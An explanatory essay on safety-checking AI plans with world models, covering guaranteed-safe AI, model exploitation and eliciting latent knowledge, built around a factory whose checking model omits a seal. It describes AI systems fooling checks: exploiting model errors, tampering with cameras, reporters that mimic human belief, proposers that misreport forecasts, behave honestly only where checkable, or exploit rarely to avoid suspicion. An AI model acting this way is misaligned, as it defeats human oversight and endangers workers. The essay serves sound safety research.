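# Getting an AI that proposes plans to reveal what it knows and the model checking its plans does not

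## How can a plan be proved safe and still cause harm?

Several proposals for using very capable AI systems safely divide the work between two systems. A *proposer* generates plans, such as a production schedule or the settings for a power grid. A separate *checking model* represents the part of the world that a plan would affect and predicts the plan's consequences. People carry out the plan only if the predicted risk is low enough. They don't have to trust the proposer, but they do have to trust the checking model, because a plan that is harmful in reality but harmless in the model will pass. A mistake or omission in the model that lets this happen is an *exploitable error*, and a proposer that predicts the world better than the checking model is well placed to find one.

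### A guarantee relative to a model

In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors described a general form of this design, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides evidence, in the strongest case a formal proof, that the system or its plan meets the specification relative to the world model.

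*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, turned the design into a workflow with a "gatekeeper". A specification in this workflow might cap the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the controller had done nothing. Proofs of such caps are hard to find, so a powerful black-box AI searches for them and must supply a certificate with each answer, containing enough detail for a very simple program to confirm it. Engineers can verify that program by hand. The program rejects a bad proof whether the black box was confused or dishonest.

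The program confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises, and the world model is one of those premises. If the model leaves out a valve, a correct proof about the modelled plant does not cover what happens when the real valve sticks. Ammann acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's rewritten thesis of May 2026, that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and those are what humans need to audit.

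Dalrymple and co-authors ranked world models by how much assurance they give. A black-box simulator, a trained network whose predictions people can test but whose workings they cannot read, is low on the scale. A learned system that generates causal models ranks next, since people can test whether it gives enough credence to scientists' existing models. Explicit causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law rank higher still. Auditing improves on the black box because an expert can question every line, but it helps less with omissions because the auditor has to think of a missing part to notice it.

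### Why the proposer may predict better

The design does not ensure that the checking model predicts as well as the proposer. The proposer may have more data. A system built on a frontier model has learned from thousands of maintenance manuals and accident reports, and it may keep learning from the plant's logs after auditors have approved the checking model. The proposer may also make better use of its computation, because it only has to guess well, while a verifier has to reason about everything the checking model allows to happen. Each detail added to that model makes proofs take more computation, so modellers have reason to keep it small.

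Then there is intelligibility. Dalrymple requires teams of humans to audit the world models, and therefore requires a modelling language that humans can understand. The proposer has no such duty. It can use whatever regularities its network has picked up, whether or not anyone has a word for them. This gap would remain even if a single AI did both jobs. The gatekeeper workflow in fact starts from separately tuned copies of a frontier model, with some copies helping to write the world model and another becoming the system that acts. The acting copy can draw on anything it has learned, while the world model contains only what the modellers managed to write down and the auditors managed to check. (Some designs limit the proposer's knowledge on purpose, which is a different way out.)

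The programme's own history suggests that the gap will be hard to close from the checking side. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general frontier systems improved so fast that training specialised ones no longer looked like the best use of the programme's effort. The programme therefore cancelled its machine-learning part and, as Ammann reports, moved the £18 million earmarked for it into tools for modelling and proof. Its applications now start with cybersecurity, which is a sensible choice, and verified software has a good record. The seL4 microkernel, the formally verified core of an operating system, withstood professional attackers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But software is easier to model than a building full of pipes and chemicals, because its code already describes it almost completely.

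### What an exploitable error looks like

The simplest kind of modeling error is a wrong number in a model that otherwise has the right parts and rules. Suppose the model has a relief valve opening at 6 bar, but the installed valve opens at 8. A plan that runs the vessel at 7 bar is then safe in the model but dangerous in the plant. Ordinary operating data can often reveal this kind of error, because the model makes a definite prediction about something people measure.

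A missing variable is harder to notice. Suppose a warehouse model tracks temperature and stock levels but not the charge in the backup batteries. A plan that drains the batteries to save money looks free of risk. The model makes no prediction about the batteries, so there is nothing to check against a reading.

When a mechanism is missing, the model has all the relevant quantities but lacks a rule that connects them. For example, a model used to check cleaning schedules may include the correct amounts and individual hazards of bleach and ammonia, but not the reaction between them. A plan that sends both down the same drain within an hour would pass the check, and the drain would give off toxic gas. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* makes the general point that actions can have effects a planning model does not expose, so a plan can reach its goal in the model but have additional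 effects in the world.

Monitoring offers some protection against all of these. Both versions of the ARIA thesis call for checking, while a system runs, whether new observations still fit the model. The 2024 version adds a backup controller that takes over when verification of the main one fails. This may well be enough when the world diverges from the model slowly, but in a sudden divergence the readings fit the model until something breaks. A capable system might also tamper with the sensors, which is a separate problem.

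### Small errors over many steps

Even a model with no large error loses reliability as plans get longer. Dalrymple and co-authors give a short calculation. Suppose that at each step the chance of the model being wrong about what happens next is at most $e$. The prediction survives the first step with probability at least $1-e$. If it has survived so far, it survives the next step with probability at least $1-e$ again. Over $n$ steps the guarantee is therefore at least

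$$(1-e)^n.$$

If the model's chance of error at each step, $e$, is one in a thousand, the chance that it makes no errors is about 90% over a hundred steps and about 37% over a thousand. A 1% limit on harm is much more demanding. Keeping the chance of any model error under 1% over a hundred steps requires an $e$ of about one in ten thousand. That chance is added to the harm the model predicts, so a plan with a predicted harm of 0.5% would have a guaranteed ceiling of about 1.5%, which is over the limit. Most errors would hurt nobody, but the calculation counts them all as harmful because a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

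The same accumulation affects the limit itself. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) compares guardrails that block any action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a threshold. One of them, included for comparison, has no model error because it uses the true probabilities, which a real guardrail wouldn't have. In simulation it kept deaths near zero when the threshold was strict enough, but with the threshold at 10% the agent's chance of dying was high. A tolerable risk may become intolerable when repeated at every step, which is a reason to apply a limit like the factory's below to whole plans.

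### Why a good average misleads

The bound $e$ has to hold at every step of the plan that people carry out, but testers usually have only an average. Suppose engineers try a checking model on a thousand plans and find that its harm estimates are off by about 0.02 percentage points on average, which is small compared with a 1% limit. The model could be exact on 999 of those plans and assign 0.5% to one plan whose real risk is 20%, because an error of 19.5 points spread over a thousand plans averages 0.0195. Someone who picks plans at random will pick the bad one about once in a thousand tries, but a proposer that searches for high output will submit it every time if it is the most productive plan that passes.

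Even when nobody is searching, the check tends to approve plans whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose a hundred plans each carry a true risk of 1.5%, and the model overestimates the risk by 0.8 points for half of them and underestimates it by the same amount for the rest. The fifty plans it puts at 2.3% fail, and the fifty it puts at 0.7% pass. Although the model's errors average zero, it has underestimated the risk of every approved plan, and all of them are over the limit. Yu (2026) likewise concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to use.

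Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by collecting rewards, have long known the searching version of this problem as *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy (a rule for choosing actions) finding places where the learned model is wrong and earning high returns there that do not carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when one can rule it out. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected value of policy $\pi$ if the world behaves as model $T$ describes. Two models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

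$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The paper proves that such a reversal always exists in any set of policies that contains all small variations of some policy, unless reality and the checking model rank every policy identically or one of them rates all policies the same. Intuitively, if the direction of improvement in reality differs at all from the direction of improvement under the checking model, some small change of policy is better by one and worse by the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not rule out these reversals.

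Taken alone, this result is weaker than it sounds. Many of the reversals will be tiny, as the paper concedes, and a reversed ranking is not yet a dangerous plan that slips under a fixed limit. The paper's second result is more useful here. It gives the longest planning horizon within which no reversal can exceed a chosen size $\varepsilon$ under both models:

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

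Rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, and $\delta$ is the largest distance, over all states and actions, between the two models' predictions for the next step. If we tolerate a reversal worth one full step's reward, a model with $\delta = 0.01$ is accurate enough for plans of 11 steps. Plans of 101 steps require $\delta = 0.0001$, so planning about nine times further takes a model a hundred times more accurate. Testing a sample of plans does not measure $\delta$, because the largest disagreement may lie outside the sample.

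The problem appears milder in experiments. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a simulated task in which a two-link arm has to swing itself upright. The differences were small, which the paper suggests is probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated its return, by about 2.1 units at the shortest horizon and 2.5 at the longest. It attributes such a gap to the way it trained its value estimates. A planner that combined gradient-based optimisation with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did.

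These results are evidence against the idea that any optimiser will immediately exploit a learned model's errors. They are weaker evidence about the proposer, because the planners in these experiments knew nothing about the world beyond the model they were planning in and could find its errors only by chance. A proposer with better predictions of its own can compare them with the model's and directly target plans where the two differ.

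### The factory

In this example, a factory runs on plans from an AI proposer. Its managers reject any plan with a *harm bound* above 1%. The harm bound is the highest probability of harm that the checking model, or any model in a set of checking models, assigns to the plan. The proposer is rewarded for output. It can choose between plan A and plan B, which runs the line at a lower temperature.

The checking model omits a seal. The proposer has learned that the seal can crack at plan B's temperature. We assume the two forecasts agree on plan A, where the seal holds.

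| | Output, checking model | Harm, checking model | Output, proposer | Harm, proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 0.8% | 100 | 0.8% |
| Plan B | 90 | 0.5% | 130 | 20% |

Both plans pass, and plan B is safer by the checking model's figures. The proposer submits plan B because its output is 130 rather than 100, and the 20% risk doesn't reduce the proposer's reward. If the proposer's forecast is right, the managers have approved a plan with twenty times the risk they allow. The proof is valid, and the auditors may have carefully checked every line they were given. A better forecast and a reward for output are enough to produce this result, even if the proposer intends no harm.

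The model is missing a variable for the seal. A small repair, adding the seal and a rule for how it behaves in the cold, would raise the harm bound for plan B to about 20%. The managers cannot make this repair because they do not know that anything is missing. The proposer knows about the seal, but can the managers get it to say what it knows?

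## What does the sensor-tampering example show about asking an AI what it knows?

The managers' simplest option is to ask the proposer about plan B. They could first train it to answer questions about its own plans, using questions whose answers they already know. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault whose AI can fool its own camera to explain why this might not work. *Latent knowledge* is information that a trained system uses to predict or act but does not report. Researchers often call the problem of eliciting it ELK.

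### The vault and its camera

The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond. It has a camera and many moving parts, which in the right combination can stop even a clever thief. People can't work out the right combinations, so an AI does. Its *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People rate how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and selects the one whose predicted video gets the highest rating from that model.

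Now suppose the search finds a sequence of actions that lowers a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief walks out with the real one. The predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal throughout, so people rate it highly, the vault carries out the plan, and the diamond is stolen. This can happen without theft being the goal of any part of the system, because the search looks for videos that people rate highly, and a video of the picture rates as well as one of the real diamond.

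Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense have known about the screen, because it would have predicted an empty pedestal if it had treated the camera as still showing the room. One correct video is weak evidence for this, since a predictor that accounted for neither the theft nor the screen would also predict a diamond. Accuracy over many plans is stronger evidence. A predictor that also predicts the video correctly when the screen comes down too late, or rips an hour after the theft, has to keep track of the screen somewhere in its computation.

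More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on people installing sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them. A guard who goes to look is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself. The researchers would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

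### Two ways to give the same answers

Engineers add a *reporter*, a second output on the predictor's network that draws on the same computation to answer questions in ordinary language. They can train it only on cases where people know the truth, so they let a weak AI run the vault. This AI may sometimes block the camera, but so clumsily that anyone watching notices. The engineers hope a reporter that gets these easy questions right will also get the hard ones right.

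Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simplified case in which the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*. This is a diagram in which arrows connect variables, with a rule that gives the probability of each variable's values based on the variables that point to it. After observing some of the variables, a reasoner can calculate probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

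A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. It finds the diamond among the points and gives the matching human value. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, runs the human net on them, and gives the answer a person would give after seeing the same things. When the screen is down, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on its pedestal.

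In symbols, let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $v(z)$ the video it predicts and $a$ the actions. The direct translator computes some function $T(z)$. The human simulator computes $H(v(z),a)$, where $H$ stands for human inference. The training labels come from people who watched the video and saw the actions, so every label equals $H(v(z),a)$ if the predicted video is accurate. The human simulator therefore makes no errors in training. The direct translator makes none either as long as the people are right, because then

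$$T(z) = H(v(z),a)$$

in every training case. The training loss, which measures how far a reporter's answers are from the labels, is the same for both, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The direct translator and the human simulator fit correct labels equally well, but mistakes by the labellers favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and the same trick of the light fools them in three. The direct translator disagrees with three labels, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 10,000. Christiano and colleagues think engineers could probably control such errors, for example by penalising only answers that a labeller is confident are wrong and having a second AI point out how a label might be mistaken. They worry more that training could produce a human simulator even when every label is correct.

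The factory's managers would face the same tie. Suppose they train a reporter on plans like plan A and use the checking model's figures as labels. A direct translator answers 0.8% for plan A because that is the proposer's prediction. A reporter that imitates the checking model also answers 0.8%. On plan B the direct translator would answer 20% and the imitator 0.5%, but the managers have no label that would identify the imitator. They might even find its answer reassuring, because it matches their own model's figure.

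### When a wrong answer counts

A system can give a wrong answer because it misunderstood the question or didn't know the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore count a case against a training method only if it meets three conditions.

- The system understands the question. It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about, say, diamonds and rooms.
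- The answer is plainly wrong about something concrete. Swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies, but replacing its atoms one by one over many years is too much of a borderline case.
- The system knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

They admit they have no formal definition of knowledge, but they don't think they need one yet, because the methods they have examined all fail in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the system knew.

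The conditions allow thefts that nobody understands. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, Cotra explained that the thief may use technology beyond human comprehension. People only have to understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

This helps the factory's managers, who can't ask about a seal they have never thought of but can ask whether plan B is likely to hurt anyone. A truthful answer would not tell them what to repair, though. Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that attributed the theft to chance, as long as it reported that the diamond was gone. With such a reporter, the managers could stop plan B, but the seal would still be missing from the checking model, and they would need another truthful answer to stop the next plan that ran the line cold.

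### Letting the plan-maker label the outcome

One way to train an AI to report what it knows, rather than what an observer would believe, is to find training cases where the label is right but an observer would be wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator then labels what happened.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of if they went looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer studies the video and the actions, thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator labels the example as tampering, so a reporter that imitates the observer loses points in training, while the direct translator gets the answer right.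 The operator needn't be any cleverer than the observer, because they already know which vulnerability their plan exploits.

But training could produce a better simulator. The operator's plan makes sense in human terms, so the observer could follow it if the operator explained it. A reporter could therefore imitate an extremely patient observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9. This reporter would err only where the predictor had missed the operator's trick. The direct translator would err there too, so the two reporters would again do equally well.

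An AI that reports what it knows and one that reports what a patient human observer would conclude give different answers only after training, when the search finds an attack that relies on something no person knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous. The patient observer checks the hundred known vulnerabilities, finds nothing and reports that the diamond is safe. The operator could demonstrate more kinds of attack if people learned more. AI systems could help them do science, or gradient descent could search for better human models (*imitative generalization*). But the problem returns if the predictor's concepts are too far from human ones (an *ontology mismatch*).

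The proposer could label its own plans, since it also knows what it built them around, but the labels in the vault are only as reliable as the operator is honest. If the managers accepted the proposer's own label for plan B, they would be assuming the honesty they were trying to train.

### Penalising the human simulator

Engineers might be able to distinguish the two reporters by their inner workings if they can't do so by their answers. They can add a penalty to the training loss for some structural property of the reporter, so that when two reporters answer equally well, training favours the one with the lower penalty.

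Complexity is a natural property to penalise, because a human simulator has to contain the whole human net and a way of reasoning with it, while a direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor's, while the simulator's depends only on the human net. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, counting the people in it is easy. The translation gets longer if the predictor works with molecules, and longer still with atoms or fields, until it may eventually be longer than a description of how people think.

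Christiano and colleagues check this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells, while their imaginary humans see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects with sizes and typical movements. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so doubling the number of cells in the patterns about doubles what it has to store. As the patterns grow, the rules for how the objects behave take up less space by comparison, so once the objects are large enough, the simulator can be the simpler reporter.

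A penalty on computing time might also favor the translator, because the simulator must reason through the human net to answer even one question, while the translator may be able to look the answer up in work the predictor has already done. But the lookup can also take a lot of computation. If the predictor's net has $10^{13}$ variables, a single human concept may depend on a large share of them. The simulator's computing time stays fixed as the predictor grows, provided the training questions don't require very hard inference. Very hard inference problems, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, stump the translator too and so give it no advantage. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones because they can't rule out a clever set of training questions for which translating is the fastest way to answer correctly.

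A refined version of the time penalty also counts whatever part of the predictor's computation the reporter uses. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens, while the simulator needs the finished video. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever tell. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it may not yet have computed whether the thief takes the diamond, but its results already imply that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that has to be quick can stop there and answer "safe".

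These counterexamples show only that a method could fail, not that it will. Christiano and colleagues drop a method as soon as they can describe one coherent case that defeats it, however unlikely, because they want methods that still work when AI systems are far more capable than people. They advise anyone who had to act now to train many reporters with different data and penalties, and to treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. The harm bound similarly takes the highest figure from a set of checking models. The advice stops working if training rewards a reporter for raising alarms.

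### What 197 proposals achieved

In early 2022 the public could win prizes for proposing better training methods. Under the rules in Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a method earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample described so far. It could earn $50,000 if it was new to the judges and especially promising, or if breaking it took a new idea. Dalrymple, who later designed the gatekeeper workflow, received $5,000 for a proposal he had already made.

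The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. The judges awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Prizes went to proposals that required a new counterexample, and the judges found one for every main family of proposals.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. True answers should help with this. But a reporter can also help by encoding information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera.

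Other winners proposed starting with a simple predictor and developing it and the reporter together in small steps. When the predictor is simple, translating what it knows is probably the easiest way for the reporter to answer questions. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because each update needed to keep it honest is small. The judges' counterexample is a predictor that learns a fundamentally different way of predicting, as if it had been following single cells in the Game of Life and began to follow whole moving shapes. The reporter then needs a new translation from scratch, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler.

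The Alignment Research Center concluded that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. It had suspected from the start that better data alone would not be enough and that a solution would have to penalise something in the model's structure. The contest supports that view only modestly, because entrants had just weeks and the judges admitted to many fuzzy judgement calls.

The problem is still open. The Alignment Research Center's later post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* looks for a formal account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, but acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem using causal influence diagrams, which represent how an AI agent and its environment affect each other, and derives impossibility results. It also invites empirical researchers to propose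 solutions for frontier systems, so it evidently doesn't treat those results as final.

### A predictor without a stake

Much of this carries over to the factory's proposer. It has knowledge that its overseers lack, and they can train it only on answers they can judge. Christiano and colleagues note that the problem applies almost unchanged to systems that learn to act from rewards, if training has given them knowledge that helps them score well.

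The proposer has an incentive to get its plan approved, which the vault's predictor lacks. Training rewards the predictor only for predicting videos correctly. If its reporter turns out to be a human simulator, that is because training settled on the wrong function. The pressure towards deception comes from the search for plans, which will favour those that fool the reporter. In the factory, the system with an incentive to get the plan approved also answers the question about it. If the proposer reveals the 20%, the managers reject plan B and its output falls from 130 to 100. Christiano and colleagues explicitly leave the incentives of powerful optimisers out of their main analysis.

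Christiano and colleagues also discuss *learned optimizers*, which are closer to the proposer's case. These are trained systems that themselves search for whatever scores well, perhaps by trying out options in an inner model of the world. The inner model then contains the knowledge people want, but the system can also use it to predict which answers people will like. A sufficiently powerful system can probably also detect whether a given case could have appeared in its training, so it might answer truthfully wherever people can check and behave quite differently elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues sketch some remedies, such as requiring a certificate that an answer is good, but say they have "very little idea" how hard this version of the problem will be. They expect the methods they would use today to fail for large enough systems of this kind.

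This is a reason to ask a system that has nothing to gain from the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that must state in natural language the hidden variables it relies on, and whose training penalises explanations that do not support their conclusions. This design can reveal only knowledge that the system can put into words, and the paper acknowledges that the design does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the factory, such a predictor would help only if it had also learned about the seal.

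The managers have two advantages over the owners of the vault. First, someone will usually notice a cracked seal, even if only after the damage, whereas the Alignment Research Center asks contestants to allow for tampering so thorough that no later action would reveal it. Second, the managers have the checking model's forecast for every plan. If they can also get the proposer's forecast, they can compare the two before they approve anything.

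## How can we find where the proposer's predictions differ from the checking model's?

The simplest way is to have the proposer state a probability for each variable that the checking model predicts, before anyone approves the plan, and have a program compare the two forecasts. If the forecasts are close, the usual check goes ahead. If not, the managers reject the plan, run more tests or ask human reviewers to investigate.

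### Comparing forecasts before approval

Both systems have to forecast the same event over the same period. "Someone gets hurt" and "someone needs hospital treatment within a month" can have very different probabilities even if the systems agree about the plant. A form with fixed fields helps keep the event and period the same. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that express their predictions as text. It notes that free descriptions are easy for language models to write but do little to keep a forecast consistent, while structured records are easier to verify.

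For plan B, the form might look like this:

| | Checking model | Proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure stays in range | 99% | 99% |
| Solvent vapour gets into the hall | 0.3% | 20% |
| Someone gets hurt | 0.5% | 20% |
| Output | 90 | 130 |

The managers could add the proposer to the set of checking models. The harm bound for plan B then rises from 0.5% to 20%, and the plan fails. The proposer's figure can only raise the bound, so the proposer can't get a failing plan approved by lying about its risk. If the proposer copies the checking model's 0.5%, the managers are no better off than before they asked, and they are worse off if they have relaxed their other checks because they think they now have a second opinion. The rule will also block good plans if the proposer overestimates risks.

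The managers can also look at the size of the gap. The difference in output endangers nobody, but it shows that the two systems disagree about how the line behaves in the cold. For small probabilities, ratios are a better measure than differences, because a forecast of 5% is only 4.5 points above one of 0.5% but means ten times the risk.

Large gaps also take fewer runs to test. Suppose the proposer forecasts a 20% chance that a run of plan B would hurt someone, and the checking model forecasts 0.5%. The managers try the plan on a test rig with nobody near it and count the runs that would have hurt someone. A harmful run is 40 times as likely on the proposer's forecast, so a single one is strong evidence for that forecast. A clean run is only about 1.24 times as likely on the checking model's forecast (99.5% against 80%), but fourteen clean runs favour it by about 21 to 1. If the two forecasts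 were 0.8% and 1.2%, it would take about 740 clean runs to favour the lower one by 20 to 1.

The managers can also use the form to decide where to look. The two forecasts agree about pressure but differ about vapour, so the checking model probably lacks some way for vapour to escape at normal pressure. The managers can check this by asking the proposer how likely vapour is in the hall if the pressure stays in range all day. If the answer is still about 20%, out-of-range pressure doesn't explain the vapour.

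A proposer rewarded for output has a reason to fill in the form dishonestly. Rewarding it for accurate forecasts might change that, but even a form filled in honestly can leave out the seal.

### When the form has no line for it

The form has no line for the seal because the checking model has no variable for it. This didn't matter in the example, because a cracked seal affects vapour and injuries, which are both on the form. Suppose instead that the model has no vapour variable and counts only burns, crushed limbs and explosions as harm, while the leaking vapour slowly damages workers' lungs. An honest proposer would correctly put the probability of harm at 0.5%, because the form asks only about those three kinds of harm. The proposer's forecast would match the model's, and plan B would pass.

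The managers could add a line for any harm that arises in a way the checking model does not represent. That model can't fill in this line, so the managers have nothing to compare the proposer's answer with, but they can still apply their 1% limit to it.

The managers could learn more by asking the proposer an open question, such as "What do you know that would change our assessment of plan B?" Christiano and colleagues want the vault's predictor to report facts of this kind. A cooperative proposer would mention the seal, and the managers would then also know what to repair.

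A program has nothing to compare this answer with. If the proposer answers "nothing", it may have no extra knowledge, or it may be hiding the seal. It could also bury the seal in a list of ten thousand true facts. Because the question is about what would change the managers' minds, training on their reactions could teach the proposer to find facts that alarm or reassure people, whether or not those facts matter.

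The managers can reduce some of these problems by asking the proposer only which single fact, if added to the checking model, would change the harm bound for plan B the most. They can then add that fact to a copy of the model and recalculate. Adding the fact about the seal raises the bound, while adding the colour of the pipes doesn't change it. The recalculation shows only that the fact would matter if it were true, so the managers still have to inspect the seal.

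It makes sense to use the form for every plan, because a machine can check it, and to ask open questions about plans where the forecasts differ. The managers should also ask open questions about a random sample of the other plans, because otherwise they would never hear about the lung damage.

### Judging a plan before or after it runs

The managers could instead let plans run and judge them afterwards by what actually happened. But by then, a plan may have changed the people judging it or the information they see.

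Christiano and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that leaves people obsessed with paperclips. Viewers are delighted with the outcome afterwards, but would have refused to watch if they had seen it in advance. A system trained on ratings given afterwards learns to produce such advertisements, even if it answers every factual question truthfully. Christiano and colleagues therefore train the predictor on what followed earlier actions, but have people judge the predicted outcomes before the system acts.

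A factory plan could have a similar effect by introducing an incident form on which small leaks count as maintenance. A month later the managers would see the fewest recorded incidents in years and rate the plan highly. If they had read the plan in advance, they could have objected to the form.

People who evaluate a plan in advance can still end up relying on hindsight. If a predicted future is so full of unfamiliar machinery that the managers can't tell whether it is going well, they may judge it by whether the people in it seem pleased, but the plan may be what made those people pleased. Forecasts of reports that people will write later have the same problem. Both systems might correctly predict that plan B leads to no reported incidents, because the new form hides them. The managers should therefore ask for forecasts of physical quantities, such as the concentration of vapour. Someone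 would have to tamper with a sensor to falsify a vapour reading, whereas subtly influencing the staff can be enough to change a report.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest that people today could delegate the judgement to people in the near future, who could delegate it again. The delegates would compare possible futures other than their own, so a plan would not be rated higher for pleasing the people it affects. They would still have to understand the futures they were comparing. This may be little harder than deciding what to do tomorrow if the plan is for a factory a month from now, but it would be much harder if the plan would transform a whole society.

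The managers can still record both forecasts before they approve a plan and compare them with what happens. Over many plans, this shows which system predicts better. It is a poor way to learn about the seal, though, because the managers would find out only through an accident.

### What the choice of plan B reveals

The managers can also learn from the proposer's choice of plan. A proposer that wanted high output and agreed with the checking model would have submitted plan A, which the model predicts will produce more (100 versus 90).

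Suppose the managers start with a 10% probability that the proposer knows something relevant that the checking model lacks. Call this $K$. If $K$ is true, the proposer chooses plan B half the time. If it is false, it chooses plan B only 2% of the time. After seeing it choose plan B, they should believe $K$ with probability

$$P(K\mid B)=\frac{0.10\times 0.50}{0.10\times 0.50+0.90\times 0.02}=\frac{0.050}{0.068}\approx 74\%.$$

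One surprising choice raises the probability from 10% to 74%. But the result depends heavily on the 2% figure. If the proposer would choose plan B 10% of the time for ordinary reasons, such as randomness in its search, the probability would rise only to 36%.

A figure as low as 2% is reasonable only if the managers know the proposer's goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that we can't infer both an agent's goals and its beliefs from its behaviour without further assumptions. A delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic may have a bad goal or a bad map. A proposer may choose plan B because its goal is output and it predicts 130 units, or because its goal is to save energy and all its predictions match the checking model's. The managers have some idea of the goal because they chose the reward, but the trained proposer may be pursuing a different one.

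Even if the managers are right about the goal, 74% is only the probability that the proposer knows something the checking model doesn't, and that knowledge may be harmless. Harm doesn't affect the proposer's reward, so it would have chosen plan B just as readily if the seal were sound. Its choice between two plans that pass therefore reveals what it expects about output but not about harm. The managers have a reason to investigate plan B, but they may find that the proposer has only discovered a better way to run the line.

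They will also miss some dangerous plans. Suppose the checking model predicts that plan C would produce 101 units with a 0.9% risk of harm, but the real risk is 25%. The checking model ranks this plan first, so nobody would wonder why the proposer chose it.

On the other hand, a choice is harder to fake than an answer. If the proposer submits plan A to avoid suspicion, it gives up 30 units of output and the factory never runs plan B. It could compromise by submitting plans like B only occasionally. If it chose plan B in 5% rather than half of the cases where it knew something extra, the probability of $K$ after seeing plan B would be only 22%, but it would also exploit its knowledge only a tenth as often.

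### From choices to probabilities

A single choice between two plans gives at best a ranking, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get probabilities from many choices. The method infers an agent's world model from its behaviour and goals. By comparison, planning uses a goal and a world model to determine what to do, and inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour and a world model to infer the goal.

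The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can see in full. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and doesn't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. The agent accepts goals made of steps, such as reaching a state, taking an action there and ending up in a particular next state. A goal can also be met by completing either of two sequences. A goal's *depth* $n$ is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

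The agent must be reasonably good at these goals. Its *failure rate* $\delta$ measures how far it may fall short: for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of the true probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

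The algorithm gives the agent a series of bets. In the factory, the managers could let the proposer press either a green or a red button, then run the line cold a hundred times. With green, it succeeds if vapour escapes in at most $k$ of the runs, and with red, it succeeds if vapour escapes in more than $k$. The managers only need to see which button it would press, so nobody has to run the line.

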